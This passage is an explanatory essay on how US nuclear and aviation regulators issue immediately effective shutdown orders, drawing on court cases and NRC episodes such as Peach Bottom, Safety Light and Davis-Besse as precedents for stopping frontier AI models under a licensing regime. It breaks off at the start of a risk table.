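# Immediately effective shutdown orders in nuclear and aviation regulation, and what AI licensing would need to copy

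## How a regulator can stop a licensed activity before a hearing

An immediately effective order is a government order that binds its target as soon as an official issues it and stays in force while the target contests it. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and the use of radioactive material, can shut down a power plant this way. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs, aircraft, airlines and pilots, can likewise ground every aircraft of one type. Both agencies hear objections afterwards. A licensing system for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, would need a similar power for officials to halt a dangerous model within hours, and nuclear and aviation regulation are the obvious precedents to study.

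A regulator's power to stop a licensed activity before a hearing is an exception to the usual rule. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government to take property without due process of law. The US Supreme Court said in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981) that this ordinarily entitles owners to some kind of hearing before officials take away a significant property interest. An idle reactor or a grounded fleet costs its owner money every day. The hearing can still wait, partly because the activity is licensed and partly because of a line of court cases that began with a dispute over barrels of poultry in 1906.

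### What a licence changes

A licence, such as a reactor licence or an aircraft certificate, is government permission to do something that is otherwise illegal, and it carries conditions. To shut down a reactor, the regulator only has to withdraw the licence, because running a reactor without one is illegal. Making furniture requires no licence, so a government that wants to close a furniture workshop has to find a law that the owner is breaking.

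Licensing also lets a regulator keep applying its entry requirements after it grants a licence. Under a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule on licences for radioactive material, the agency may revoke, suspend or modify a licence because of conditions that would have justified refusing the original application. If an inspection reveals such conditions, the holder can lose the licence even if no one broke a rule.

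The licence holder still has legal protections. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies act, sets general rules for taking a licence away. The rules take up three sentences in section 558(c) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code.

The opening sentence requires an agency to decide a licence application within a reasonable time and with due regard for the rights of the people affected.

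Before an agency opens proceedings to withdraw, suspend, revoke or annul a licence, it must tell the licensee in writing which facts or conduct may justify the action. It must also give the licensee an opportunity to "demonstrate or achieve compliance". The licensee can therefore keep its licence either by proving that it followed the rules all along or by correcting any violation. Under this ordinary procedure, the regulator must give the warning and then complete the proceedings before it can stop the activity.

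Under the same sentence, the regulator does not have to warn the licensee in cases of wilfulness, or where public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. The Act gives no reason for the wilfulness exception. Presumably the warning is meant to give licensees who made a mistake a second chance, and someone who knowingly broke a rule has already had a chance to comply. This exception doesn't require an emergency, so a regulator could use it against a firm that falsified its records but poses no danger today. The exception for public health, interest or safety depends on whether action is needed, so it can apply to a licensee who has a cracked pipe but did nothing wrong. "Interest" is the vaguest term in that exception, and an agency could interpret it very broadly.

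Under the closing sentence, if a licensee applies for renewal properly and on time, a licence for a continuing activity does not expire until the agency has finally decided the application. So a regulator cannot stop a reactor by delaying the renewal decision, and has to issue an order and defend it instead.

The exceptions in section 558(c) lift a duty to warn, but they do not give any agency the power to stop a licensed activity. Section 558(b) limits every agency to the powers that Congress has delegated to it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) therefore reads section 558(c) generously when it describes the section as express authority for immediately effective orders. The NRC's power to issue orders comes from the Atomic Energy Act, and the FAA's emergency power comes from an aviation statute. A new licensing law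 would likewise have to create its own stop power. The duty to warn and its exceptions would apply by default, because under section 559 a later statute displaces them only if it does so expressly.

### Why the Constitution lets the hearing wait

An agency that a statute allows to act without warning must still comply with the Constitution. The earliest of the leading cases on this point arose in Chicago. In October 1906, city health inspectors went to a cold storage warehouse and demanded 47 barrels of poultry, which they said had gone bad, so that they could destroy them. The company refused. The company said the inspectors then stopped its whole business, letting nothing in or out of a building that usually held about two million dollars' worth of goods.

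In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the city could destroy poultry its inspectors considered unfit to eat without first holding a hearing. The company had made a decent argument that there was ample time for one, since the poultry would keep in cold storage for three months, and that destroying the meat would also destroy the evidence. The Court asked who would guard the barrels in the meantime, and left it largely to the legislature to decide whether such a danger allows time for a hearing. The owner's protection was the right to sue afterwards, and the inspectors would lose that lawsuit unless a jury found that the food was unfit.

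By contrast, the Court remarked that closing the entire warehouse seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". The company's lawyer had chosen not to press the point, so the remark decided nothing, but it is an early sign that a power to seize bad barrels does not include a power to close the building.

In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry, Inc.* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the government to seize a product before a hearing even though, unlike rotten meat, it was harmless. The product was Nutrilite, a food supplement made of alfalfa, watercress, parsley and synthetic vitamins. One version of the booklet that came with it credited Nutrilite with curing or greatly helping ailments from hay fever to deafness. Officials found probable cause to believe that the booklet was misleading, without holding a hearing on that finding, and the government made eleven seizures between September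 and December 1948. The Court held that a hearing "at some stage" is enough where only property is at stake, and that Congress was free to decide that misleading labels call for the same speed as dangerous goods.

*Ewing* gives only limited support for immediately effective orders, however. The agency's finding had no effect by itself. The Attorney General had to decide whether to sue, and each seizure opened a court case in which the distributor could contest it. An agency that issues an immediately effective order needs nobody else's agreement. In dissent, Justice Jackson pointed to the trial court's findings that the government had spread its suits around the country to harass the company and hurt its trade before any court could rule. The majority was more worried that a judge who could pause these seizures could also pause urgent ones.

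*Hodel* comes closest to a modern stop order. The Surface Mining Act requires the Secretary of the Interior to halt a coal mining operation at once when a federal inspection reveals a violation that creates an immediate danger to the public or threatens significant and imminent environmental harm. For lesser violations, the operator first gets time to fix the problem. Congress had in mind Buffalo Creek in West Virginia, where a dam of mine waste collapsed in 1972, killing 124 people and leaving 4,000 homeless.

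A federal trial court had blocked the power because it thought the law left too much to inspectors' judgement. It relied on three stop orders against one company, which reviewers overturned only after the company had suffered significant losses. It also wanted the Secretary to answer requests for temporary relief within 24 hours instead of the five days the Act allowed. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed on both points. It found the Act's criteria for imminent danger specific enough, including the test of whether a rational person would accept exposure to the hazard for as long as the repair takes. The criteria were, if anything, more specific than the "emergency" wording in air safety law that an appeals court had already upheld.

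The Court counted the three overturned orders in the law's favour, as evidence that review worked. A later reversal is little comfort to a company that has already taken the losses, but the Court was judging the procedure as a whole. It said in a footnote that a pattern of abuse and arbitrary action might make a different case.

In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that let a regulator suspend a bank official first, then take up to 30 days to hold a hearing and 60 more to decide. A grand jury had indicted Mallen, the president of a small Iowa bank, in December 1986 for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The FDIC suspended Mallen without a hearing the next month. Mallen requested a hearing, got a date 19 days after the request, and sued before it took place. The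 Court ruled unanimously for the FDIC. It held that officials may act before a hearing when an important public interest requires speed and there is "substantial assurance" that the action is not baseless, which the indictment provided.

The Court allowed the 90-day wait because of the facts of Mallen's case. An independent body had already looked at the evidence against him, and a suspension could do little further harm to the reputation of a banker under indictment. The Court contrasted an earlier case, *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), in which a state suspended a horse trainer's licence for 15 days after a drugged horse ran a race. The state could suspend him before a hearing, but the delay afterwards was unconstitutional because he was as likely as not to serve the whole 15 days before the state had to prove anything.

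### Weighing a wrongful stop against a late one

These rulings rest on a balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a disabled worker whose benefits the government stopped after a written exchange but without a full hearing. To decide how much procedure the Constitution requires, a court weighs the private interest at stake, the risk that the existing procedure leads to a mistake (and how much extra safeguards would reduce that risk), and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. The Court ruled against the worker, Eldridge, even though a decision after a hearing came more than a year after the payments ended.

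To illustrate the test, suppose a chemical plant earns its owner $1 million a day. An inspector suspects a faulty pressure valve, and a hearing takes 20 days. If the agency stops the plant first and the valve is sound, the owner loses $20 million unnecessarily. If the agency waits and the valve is faulty, suppose the plant has a 1 per cent chance of exploding during those 20 days, and an explosion does $10 billion of damage. The average loss is then $100 million. Suppose also that suspicions this strong are right 40 per cent of the time.

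| | Valve faulty (40%) | Valve sound (60%) | Average loss from error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop first, hear later | $0 | $20 million | $12 million |
| Hear first, stop later | $100 million | $0 | $40 million |

Stopping the activity first does less harm on average than waiting for a hearing, and this holds as long as at least one in six such suspicions is right. If the hazard is large enough, a regulator therefore has good reason to act on evidence that falls well short of "more likely than not".

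The same calculation applies to extra safeguards. Suppose the agency gives the owner one day to reply in writing before it stops the plant, and the replies expose a third of the false alarms without clearing any faulty valve. The day saves $4 million on average and adds $2 million in risk, so it is worth allowing. If the chance of an explosion is 10 per cent, the same day adds $20 million in risk, and the reply has to wait until the plant is shut. A faster hearing after the shutdown is better than either. Cutting the wait from 20 days to 10 halves the owner's loss from a false alarm at no extra risk to the public, because the plant is not operating.

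Courts do not do this arithmetic, and in *Mathews* the Court warned that financial cost alone does not settle the matter. The Court also judged the risk of error over the general run of cases, so the 40 per cent describes a whole class of orders, and one mistaken shutdown proves little. The result depends mostly on the estimated chance of an explosion, and a new technology may have no accident record on which to base that estimate.

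With a court injunction, by contrast, the government must persuade a judge before the activity has to stop. Mallen faced both kinds of order. The FDIC suspended him on its own authority in January 1987, then obtained an injunction from the judge in his criminal trial on 29 May, under a separate provision that applies only after a conviction.

A stop order here means any official order to halt an activity, whatever its legal form. Stop orders vary a good deal, and we can compare them using four questions that apply equally well to a reactor, an aircraft fleet or an AI model.

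1. What triggers the order? For the coal mine it was a violation together with a serious and imminent threat. For the banker it was a criminal charge and a possible threat to depositors or to public confidence in the bank.
2. What proof does it need? Probable cause was enough to seize Nutrilite. The lower the bar, the more mistakes the later review has to catch.
3. Who reviews it, and how fast? The mine operator could ask the Secretary for temporary relief, get an answer within five days and then go to court. The banker might wait 90 days for the FDIC itself to decide.
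4. What releases it? Release conditions are whatever someone must show or repair before the order ends. A mine order lapses after 30 days unless officials hold a public hearing at or near the site, and an acquittal would have ended the banker's suspension. The Chicago inspectors had a release condition too: the warehouse would stay shut until the company handed over the poultry.

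## Nuclear Regulatory Commission orders: Peach Bottom in 1987 and Safety Light in 2004

The NRC and its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, have had a rule for immediately effective orders since 1962. It is now section 2.202 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 2.202). In 1987 the NRC used it to shut the Peach Bottom nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, where control room operators were sleeping on duty. In 2004 the agency used it against Safety Light, a Pennsylvania firm with about thirty employees that made self-luminous signs and had skipped payments into a clean-up fund. The NRC had good evidence in both cases, but only the Peach Bottom case was particularly urgent.

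### How 10 CFR 2.202 works

The NRC starts a case by issuing an order. Under the July 2026 text of *§ 2.202 Orders* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the NRC must state in the order the alleged violations, or the potentially hazardous conditions or other facts that it thinks justify acting. It must also specify the proposed action, the issues for a hearing and the order's effective date.

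Ordinarily, that date gives the licensee time to object before the order takes effect. The NRC can make the order immediately effective if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires this, or that the violation (or the conduct behind it) was wilful. These grounds match the exceptions to the duty to warn in section 558(c). The agency must state its reasons in the order, which gives the licensee specific reasons to challenge.

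The licensee then has 20 days, unless the NRC sets another period, to file a written answer under oath that admits or denies each charge. It can demand a hearing in the same document, and anyone else the order may harm can also ask for one. A licensee can also consent to the order, but it then gives up the hearing and any right to challenge the agreed terms in court.

A licensee that cannot wait for the hearing can file a motion to set aside the order's immediate effect, either with its answer or earlier. It must argue that the order, or the need for it to take effect immediately, is not supported by adequate evidence. Adequate evidence is the NRC's standard of proof for immediate effect, and it means more than suspicion but less than the balance of probabilities. The licensee must give specific reasons and attach affidavits or other evidence. The NRC staff must reply within five days of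 receiving the motion. A presiding officer, such as a board of the NRC's administrative judges, decides the motion and may hear live witnesses if that would help. Nobody can use subpoenas or discovery to prepare for the testimony, so the licensee may have to argue without seeing all of the agency's evidence. The presiding officer must decide "expeditiously", which the NRC interpreted in 1992 as generally within 15 days.

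The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) spelled out each side's burden in a 2015 amendment. The licensee has the burden of going forward, which means it must start the challenge and produce some evidence. The staff has the burden of persuasion, which means it must convince the judges that adequate evidence supports both the order and its immediate effect. Suppose the NRC suspends a clinic's licence because an inspector believes that its radiation alarms do not work. If the clinic files nothing, the suspension stands. If it files test records that show working alarms, the staff has to convince the judges that there is still good reason to believe the inspector. If the two sides' cases are evenly balanced, the clinic wins, though that must be rare when the standard is this low.

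While the judges consider the motion, they may not pause the order. If they rule for the staff, their decision is the agency's final word on immediate effect, and the licensee can take the question to court. If they rule for the licensee, they must refer the decision to the Commission, the small group that heads the agency. The order stays in force until the Commission acts, and the rule gives it no deadline. Within the agency, a licensee must therefore persuade both the judges and the Commission before it can restart, while the staff needs to persuade only one of them. This makes sense for a reactor that might be dangerous, since lifting the order by mistake could cause harm before anyone corrected it. It is harder to see why the Commission should not also have a deadline.

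A separate, full hearing decides whether the order was right. It is also supposed to be quick, but the presiding officer can postpone it for good cause, as far as due process allows. In January 2006 the NRC barred David Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, from the industry for five years with immediate effect. A licensing board did not rule on the ban until August 2009, more than three and a half years into it. During that time, prosecutors were pursuing a criminal case over the same events. The NRC had acknowledged in 1992 that people could lose their jobs while they contested an order, but decided that safety came first.

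### A week at Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric Company ran two reactors at Peach Bottom, on the Susquehanna River near the Maryland border. On 24 March 1987, the NRC's regional office received a tip that operators at the plant had been sleeping in the control room. Unit 2 was already offline for refuelling, and Unit 3 had just come out of a week-long shutdown.

The NRC did not close the plant that day. From 25 March it put its own inspectors in the control room almost around the clock, with two on each evening and night shift so they could relieve each other. An NRC investigator interviewed people throughout the weekend of 28 and 29 March. In *OI and Region I Cooperation on Peach Bottom*, Stello (1987), the agency's most senior staff official, credited those interviews with establishing an immediate health and safety concern and making the shutdown order possible. The NRC issued the order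 on Tuesday 31 March.

In *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room*, NRC lawyer Gutierrez (1987) recorded a phone call about the watch in the control room. The company's lawyer had passed on a claim that an operator twice had to wake a sleeping NRC inspector. Internal investigators at the NRC traced the claim to the night of 29 March and did not substantiate it. The inspector said he had become very tired at around five in the morning and gone to an office to recover, but denied sleeping. A computer log of entries and exits showed at least one inspector in the room all night, except for 27 minutes.

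The watch was still useful because it meant the NRC could let the reactor run for a week while collecting evidence. Without its own people in the control room, the NRC would have had to either shut down the plant on an unchecked tip or leave the reactor to operators who might be asleep.

The order gave the company 36 hours to put Unit 3 into cold shutdown, meaning that the nuclear chain reaction has stopped and the cooling water is below boiling point. Operators need time to power down and cool a large reactor in an orderly way. Presumably some of the operators whom the NRC no longer trusted to run the plant did this work.

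### From sleeping operators to an immediate threat

The NRC based its case on staff conduct, not broken equipment. It described its initial findings to the rest of the industry in *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). For at least five months, control room staff had at times slept or otherwise neglected their duties, particularly on the 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. shift. The NRC concluded that shift supervisors, superintendents and the plant managers above them either knew about this and condoned it, or should have known and stopped it.

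The NRC needed to show only that managers "should have known" operators were sleeping. Proving what they actually knew can take months, and the agency's investigator had had a weekend. Whether managers had tolerated the sleeping or failed to notice it in their own control room, the NRC had little reason to expect them to fix the problem while the reactor kept running.

Thomas Murley, the head of the NRC's reactor office, explained the rest of the reasoning to Maryland's members of Congress in a February 1988 briefing on the plant's restart. The company had received three fines in 1983 and 1984 for violations caused by staff errors, and another of $200,000 in June 1986. That same month, NRC reviewers described a complacent attitude towards procedures at the plant. From this record and the new findings, the NRC concluded that the company knew or should have known that its operations staff were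 unwilling or unable to follow the rules, and that it had failed to correct them. The agency could not determine that there was reasonable assurance of safe operation, so it concluded that continued operation was an immediate threat to public health and safety.

The final step is the weakest, because being unable to confirm that a plant is safe is not the same as finding that it is dangerous, and the sleeping had gone on for five months without an accident. But the NRC grants a reactor licence only if it has reasonable assurance of safety, so it could argue that the licence no longer had a basis. The conclusion also makes engineering sense, because operators have to respond when something goes wrong, and a sleeping crew removes that safeguard even when the plant is running normally.

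Later evidence supported the early findings. NRC staff received the full investigation report in December 1987, more than eight months after the order. The following summer, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) summarised the evidence that operators had left the control room area unattended, slept, played video games and read material unrelated to their work. On at least two occasions, three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at once, according to NRC testimony reported in the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

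The NRC already had staff at the site, which is awkward for the agency. Peach Bottom had three resident inspectors, NRC employees who work at a plant full time, by the time of Murley's briefing, when most stations with two reactors had two. In June 1985 an NRC inspector had seen a Unit 3 operator sitting at the control panel with eyes closed and head tilted back. The operator denied being asleep and claimed to have been fooling the inspector. The NRC held a conference with the company and the operator, who faced some personnel action.

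Yet the NRC learned how widespread the sleeping was only from a tip. Much of it happened at night, and the supervisors best placed to see it did not report it. An inspector who works at a plant evidently cannot see everything its staff want to hide. Once the tip arrived, the NRC's access to the site allowed inspectors to be in the control room the next day.

### Two years to restart

The NRC took a week to shut Peach Bottom and did not let it reopen for two years. Before proposing to run either reactor, the company had to get the NRC's regional administrator to approve a detailed plan for safe operation. It submitted one in August 1987. The NRC objected that the plan did not clearly connect the problems to their causes and remedies, or acknowledge that corporate management had failed to notice the problems. The company revised its corporate plan in November and reorganised in January 1988.

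By then the company needed more than approval of the plan. Murley described a special panel of NRC managers, an on-site team inspection, public meetings, written comments from the governor and a final review by the Commission. If the Commission agreed to a restart, inspectors would cover the start-up around the clock, and the company would have to stop at a series of "hold points" until the NRC let it continue.

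Congress asked its auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to review how the NRC decides on restarts. In *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), GAO called the agency's restart actions reasonable but found that it lacked criteria for them. GAO recommended that every restart involve an approved corrective plan, inspections to check that the company had carried it out, an independent review of the NRC's own actions, and public participation. The NRC adopted guidelines that included all four in March 1990.

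The finding needs some qualification, because NRC staff issued internal restart guidelines in July 1988. *Staff Guidelines Concerning Plant Restart Approval* (Stello, 1988) expanded them that November with general criteria for the issues to consider. But Peach Bottom had already been shut for nearly sixteen months when the July guidelines appeared. For most of the first year and a half, the company was trying to satisfy requirements that the NRC was still working out.

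The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987), which regulated the company's electricity prices, put the cost of replacement power during the shutdown at $5,852,425 for April 1987, or about $195,000 a day, though the company disputed the figure. State law barred utilities from charging customers for the extra energy costs of an outage caused by imprudent management. The company said it would not try to charge customers these costs for any period when the NRC's order was the sole cause of the outage. The state commission opened an investigation anyway and put the burden of proof on the company.

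The fines came later and were small compared with the cost of the shutdown. In August 1988 the NRC proposed to fine the company $1.25 million, the largest fine in the agency's history. It also announced fines of $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 present or former operators, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reported. The NRC had never fined individual operators before. By April 1989 the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, including plant modifications, replacement power and its share of the fine. The whole fine was about half a per cent of that. A shutdown order is legally a safety measure, but it can cost a company far more than the penalty for the same conduct.

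In April 1989 the Commission voted 3 to 0 to lift the order. One commissioner abstained because of past service on the company's board, and another was abroad. By then the company had replaced managers at every level from shift manager to chief executive, about half of them with outsiders, and had started to promote people for performance instead of seniority. Of the 39 control room operators, 24 had been there at the time of the shutdown, and all of them had been retrained. The company had also replaced the high-backed chairs in the control room with less comfortable ones. It still needed several months to complete a list of technical items before it could return the plant to full power.

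### Was Peach Bottom the only ordered shutdown?

The NRC had ordered nuclear power plants to shut down before Peach Bottom, although Three Mile Island Alert (TMIA), a campaign group, describes that order as the first and only one. On 13 March 1979 the NRC ordered five reactors (Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia) to shut down because of an arithmetical error. An engineering firm, Stone & Webster, had used a computer program to calculate the strain an earthquake would put on safety-related pipes. The program added the forces from horizontal and vertical shaking with their plus and minus signs, so they could cancel out. For forces of +30 and −20, it would predict a load of 10, while adding the sizes gives 50 and the square-root method in newer programs gives about 36. The NRC learned of the error at a meeting on 8 March. Five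 days later its head of reactor regulation, Denton (1979), signed immediately effective orders for the Surry reactors, giving Surry 1 48 hours to reach cold shutdown. Both reactors had to stay shut until their owner had redone the calculations with a correct program and repaired whatever failed to meet the engineering code.

At most three of the five reactors covered by the 1979 orders were running, because Surry 2 was already shut for repairs and Beaver Valley's owner had suspended operation on 9 March. That is still enough to disprove the claim. In July 1983, the NRC also ordered five reactors to shut within 30 days for pipe inspections, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes*. Peach Bottom may have been the first reactor that the agency closed over the conduct of the plant's staff.

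Surry's owner had a much clearer way to end its shutdown than Peach Bottom's owner did, because the NRC could put the remedy in the order on the first day. It is much easier to check whether a pipe calculation is correct than whether a company's attitude to safety has improved enough. The 1979 case began less well, however. Beaver Valley's owner had mentioned differences between computer programs in a report to the NRC in December 1978, without elaborating, and the NRC later wrote that it was troubled by how long the discovery and correction had taken. The power to issue an order in five days does not help much if the regulator takes months to learn the crucial fact.

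### Safety Light: immediate effect without an emergency

Safety Light made signs that glow with tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, at a contaminated site in Bloomsburg. It had one NRC licence for manufacturing and another for cleaning up parts of the site. Estimates of the clean-up cost ranged from $50 million to $120 million. The NRC normally requires a licensee to pay the clean-up cost into a fund in advance or have someone guarantee it, and Safety Light could do neither. In 1999 the NRC exempted the company on condition that it pay $7,000 a month into a trust fund, rising to $9,000. The payments would total $492,000 over five years, less than 1 per cent of the low estimate.

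Under the licences, the exemption would end on the date of any missed payment. Safety Light missed at least 11 of the 60, and in November 2003 it was $81,000 behind. Its vice-president, William Lynch, had used the money to pay employees and suppliers, reasoning that a bankrupt company could not pay into the fund. Lynch did not tell the NRC about the missed payments, but later pointed out that they showed in the monthly statements the agency received from the fund's trustee. When the fund was too low to pay for a planned removal of radioactive waste, an NRC employee met the plant manager to discuss the shortage. The manager called the next day, with Lynch's permission, to admit the missed payments.

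The NRC then took more than a year to act. Its investigators interviewed the company's officers under oath and concluded in March 2004 that they had deliberately broken the licence condition. In July the officers gave their side at a conference. On 10 December 2004 the staff suspended both licences with immediate effect and refused to renew them. The licences were due to expire three weeks later. Without the suspension, the renewal rule in section 558(c) would probably have allowed Safety Light to keep working while it contested the refusal.

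The staff argued for immediate effect on two alternative grounds. The first was that the violation was wilful, and the second was that it had serious implications for health and safety, because the fund was meant to pay for the disposal of radioactive waste. On 29 December 2004, Safety Light filed a motion to end the immediate effect. A board of three judges heard argument on 13 January 2005 and ruled for the staff on 24 January, 26 days after the motion, compared with the usual 15.

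According to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2005), adequate evidence exists when the facts known to the staff, or reasonably trustworthy information, would lead a reasonably cautious person to believe the charges. The Commission had compared this to probable cause, the standard police must meet to arrest someone. In a case like Safety Light's, the staff needed adequate evidence that the company had broken a requirement and that the violation was wilful or posed a risk that called for immediate action.

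Safety Light admitted that it had missed the payments but denied that this was wilful, arguing that it had run out of money and had never meant to flout its licences. The board replied that wilfulness does not require a bad motive. It is enough that a company knows what a rule requires and chooses not to do it, or shows careless disregard for its duties. Lynch had admitted in an affidavit to knowing about the payments and deciding not to make them. The staff could have met a much stricter standard with that admission, so the case is more useful for explaining adequate evidence than for testing it.

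The board did not rule on the safety ground, but it hinted in a footnote that the ground was weak. The NRC had found Safety Light in adequate compliance with its requirements after a four-month inspection that ended on 4 November 2004. Five weeks later, the staff cited a threat to health and safety. The company had resumed its monthly payments and was catching up on the arrears, and it sent the last $36,949.61 on the day it filed its motion.

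There is a decent argument for acting against wilful violations anyway. The NRC cannot watch every licensee all the time, so it relies on them to follow the rules and report their own failures. If a company knowingly breaks a condition and keeps quiet, the agency has reason to doubt everything else it reports. But such doubt does not always need a remedy before a hearing. The NRC had known about Safety Light's missed payments for a year, and its own inspectors had just found the site in order, so it is hard to see what the public would have lost if the company had kept operating until a hearing. The board stressed that it had decided only that the order could stay in force in the meantime, not whether suspension was a reasonable penalty. For a company with thirty employees and little cash, the interim suspension may matter more than the eventual result.

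### How often the NRC issues such orders now

Orders of any kind are now a small part of the NRC's enforcement work. In 2025 the agency took 71 escalated enforcement actions, which address more serious violations, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). Of these, 56 were notices of violation without a fine and 12 were notices with one, so at most three were orders. The year before, three of the 73 actions in the NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* were confirmatory orders, which make binding what a licensee has already agreed to do. The NRC proposed $203,400 in fines in 2025, none of them against a reactor operator.

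These numbers do not measure how much the power matters. Perhaps few plants now give the NRC cause to use it. Owners may also shut down voluntarily when they expect an order, as Beaver Valley's owner did four days before the NRC issued one, and the enforcement figures do not include voluntary shutdowns.

The NRC has been rewriting many of its procedures under the ADVANCE Act of 2024 and a presidential order of May 2025, mostly to approve reactors faster. A November 2025 rule removed some of its rules of practice (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice*, 2025), but in July 2026 section 2.202 still contained the full procedure for immediately effective orders. The agency announced a larger overhaul of its hearings on 30 October 2026 (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). It published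 the rule on 3 November (Gayed, *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, 2026), and the rule was to take effect 30 days later.

The new rule, which the NRC had proposed in March as *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), covers contested hearings on licence applications. It appears not to affect challenges to enforcement orders. Notices of licensing hearings must now include a date by which the NRC expects to finish, about a year away in most cases and six months in the simplest. A company that contests an immediately effective order still gets no such date, because section 2.202 requires only that the hearing be expeditious.

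## Davis-Besse in 2001: a shutdown order that was drafted and not issued

In November 2001, NRC staff drafted an immediately effective order to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor in northwestern Ohio by the end of the year. The agency's lawyers raised no legal objection and every required office approved the order, but the NRC never issued it. The reactor ran until 16 February 2002. A few weeks later, workers discovered that acid had eaten through its steel lid, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick.

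### Cracks at similar reactors

Davis-Besse is a pressurised water reactor, in which water under high pressure carries heat away from the fuel. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but corrodes ordinary steel. The reactor vessel's lid is more than six inches thick and has 69 nozzles, metal tubes through which the control rods enter. If a nozzle cracks lengthwise, water seeps out. A crack that runs around the nozzle is more dangerous, because the pressure could eject the nozzle and leave a hole in the lid. The reactor would then lose cooling water, and its fuel could melt if the emergency cooling also failed.

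*NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2002) reports that operators found cracked nozzles at four reactors between November 2000 and April 2001, and that two of these reactors had the more dangerous kind of crack. On 3 August 2001 the NRC responded with Bulletin 2001-01. It asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors, of which there were 12, to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown. By mid-November ten owners had inspected or agreed to do so by the deadline, and the NRC had given another a 19-day extension.

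That left Davis-Besse, whose owner, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, wanted to wait until 30 March 2002, when it planned to stop the reactor anyway for refuelling. It argued in a letter to the NRC that its calculations of crack growth and accident risk showed adequate safety margins until then. It also objected that an extra shutdown would be expensive and might strain winter electricity supplies, that inspection crews and equipment were scarce, and that the inspectors would receive more radiation than during a refuelling shutdown. FirstEnergy sent photographs of the lid from 1996, 1998 and 2000, but they were too poor to convince the NRC staff.

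The staff had good reason to expect cracks. Davis-Besse was one of seven operating reactors made by Babcock & Wilcox, and the owners of the other six had all inspected their nozzles and found cracks. On 16 November the head of the NRC's reactor office sent the draft order to William Travers, the agency's most senior staff official. Travers sent it to the five commissioners on 21 November, under the heading *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*. The staff planned to issue it after giving the commissioners five working days to consider it. The order would have required FirstEnergy to shut the reactor down by 31 December and keep it shut down until inspections gave reasonable assurance that the nozzles were sound.

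### Two votes

On about 27 November, a senior manager from the reactor office phoned FirstEnergy's president, told him the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the NRC not to issue it. FirstEnergy sent a list of measures that afternoon. It would shut down on 16 February, the earliest date for which it could get replacement fuel. Until then it would run the cooling water at 598 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 605, and do less maintenance on backup safety systems so that they would be available more often. The NRC also understood the company to be offering an operator dedicated to starting emergency cooling.

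The next day, after a public meeting with the company, between 12 and 16 NRC staff met for several hours and voted twice. In the first vote, three people chose the order over FirstEnergy's offer. The manager running the meeting then asked whether they thought a nozzle ejection or another significant safety event would happen before 16 February. Everyone agreed it was unlikely. On 29 November the head of the reactor office checked that the three dissenters did not want to file a formal objection, and accepted the offer. The NRC confirmed its acceptance in a letter to FirstEnergy on 4 December.

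The staff had asked in the draft order whether they could be confident that the reactor was safe, but by the final vote they were asking whether they expected an accident, and the change made a great difference. They estimated a 1 in 50 chance of a nozzle ejection per year, or about 1 in 400 over the extra weeks, so they could honestly call one unlikely. But NRC rules call for an "extremely low probability" that the barrier holding in the cooling water will rupture, and 1 in 50 a year hardly meets that standard.

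### How the staff estimated the risk

A May 2004 report by Congress's auditors at GAO, GAO-04-415, found that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut down a plant, so for Davis-Besse the staff used its guidance on changes to reactor licences. They asked whether the plant would follow five safety principles: meet current rules, keep several layers of protection, maintain safety margins, add little to the risk of core damage, and monitor the problem.

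In mid-September, the staff thought that Davis-Besse met only one of the five principles in the guidance, the one about current rules. They thought it failed the principle about core damage because the estimated risk was close to unacceptable and very uncertain. On 30 November, the staff told the commissioners' assistants that the plant did not explicitly meet four of the five principles, all but the one about core damage. The guidance did not rank the principles or specify what to do when a plant failed some of them, so the staff could let the reactor run based on the one principle they had thought it failed in September.

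The staff estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a cracked nozzle would cause a serious loss of cooling water. They multiplied this by 1 in 370, FirstEnergy's figure for the chance that such an accident would damage the core, to get a core damage risk of about 1 in 18,500 per year. For the period from 31 December to 16 February, the NRC gave a figure of 1 in 200,000, though scaling the annual risk to that period gives about 1 in 144,000. GAO compared these estimates with limits in NRC guidance on changing licences and relaxing technical requirements.

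| | Per year | 31 December to 16 February |
|---|---|---|
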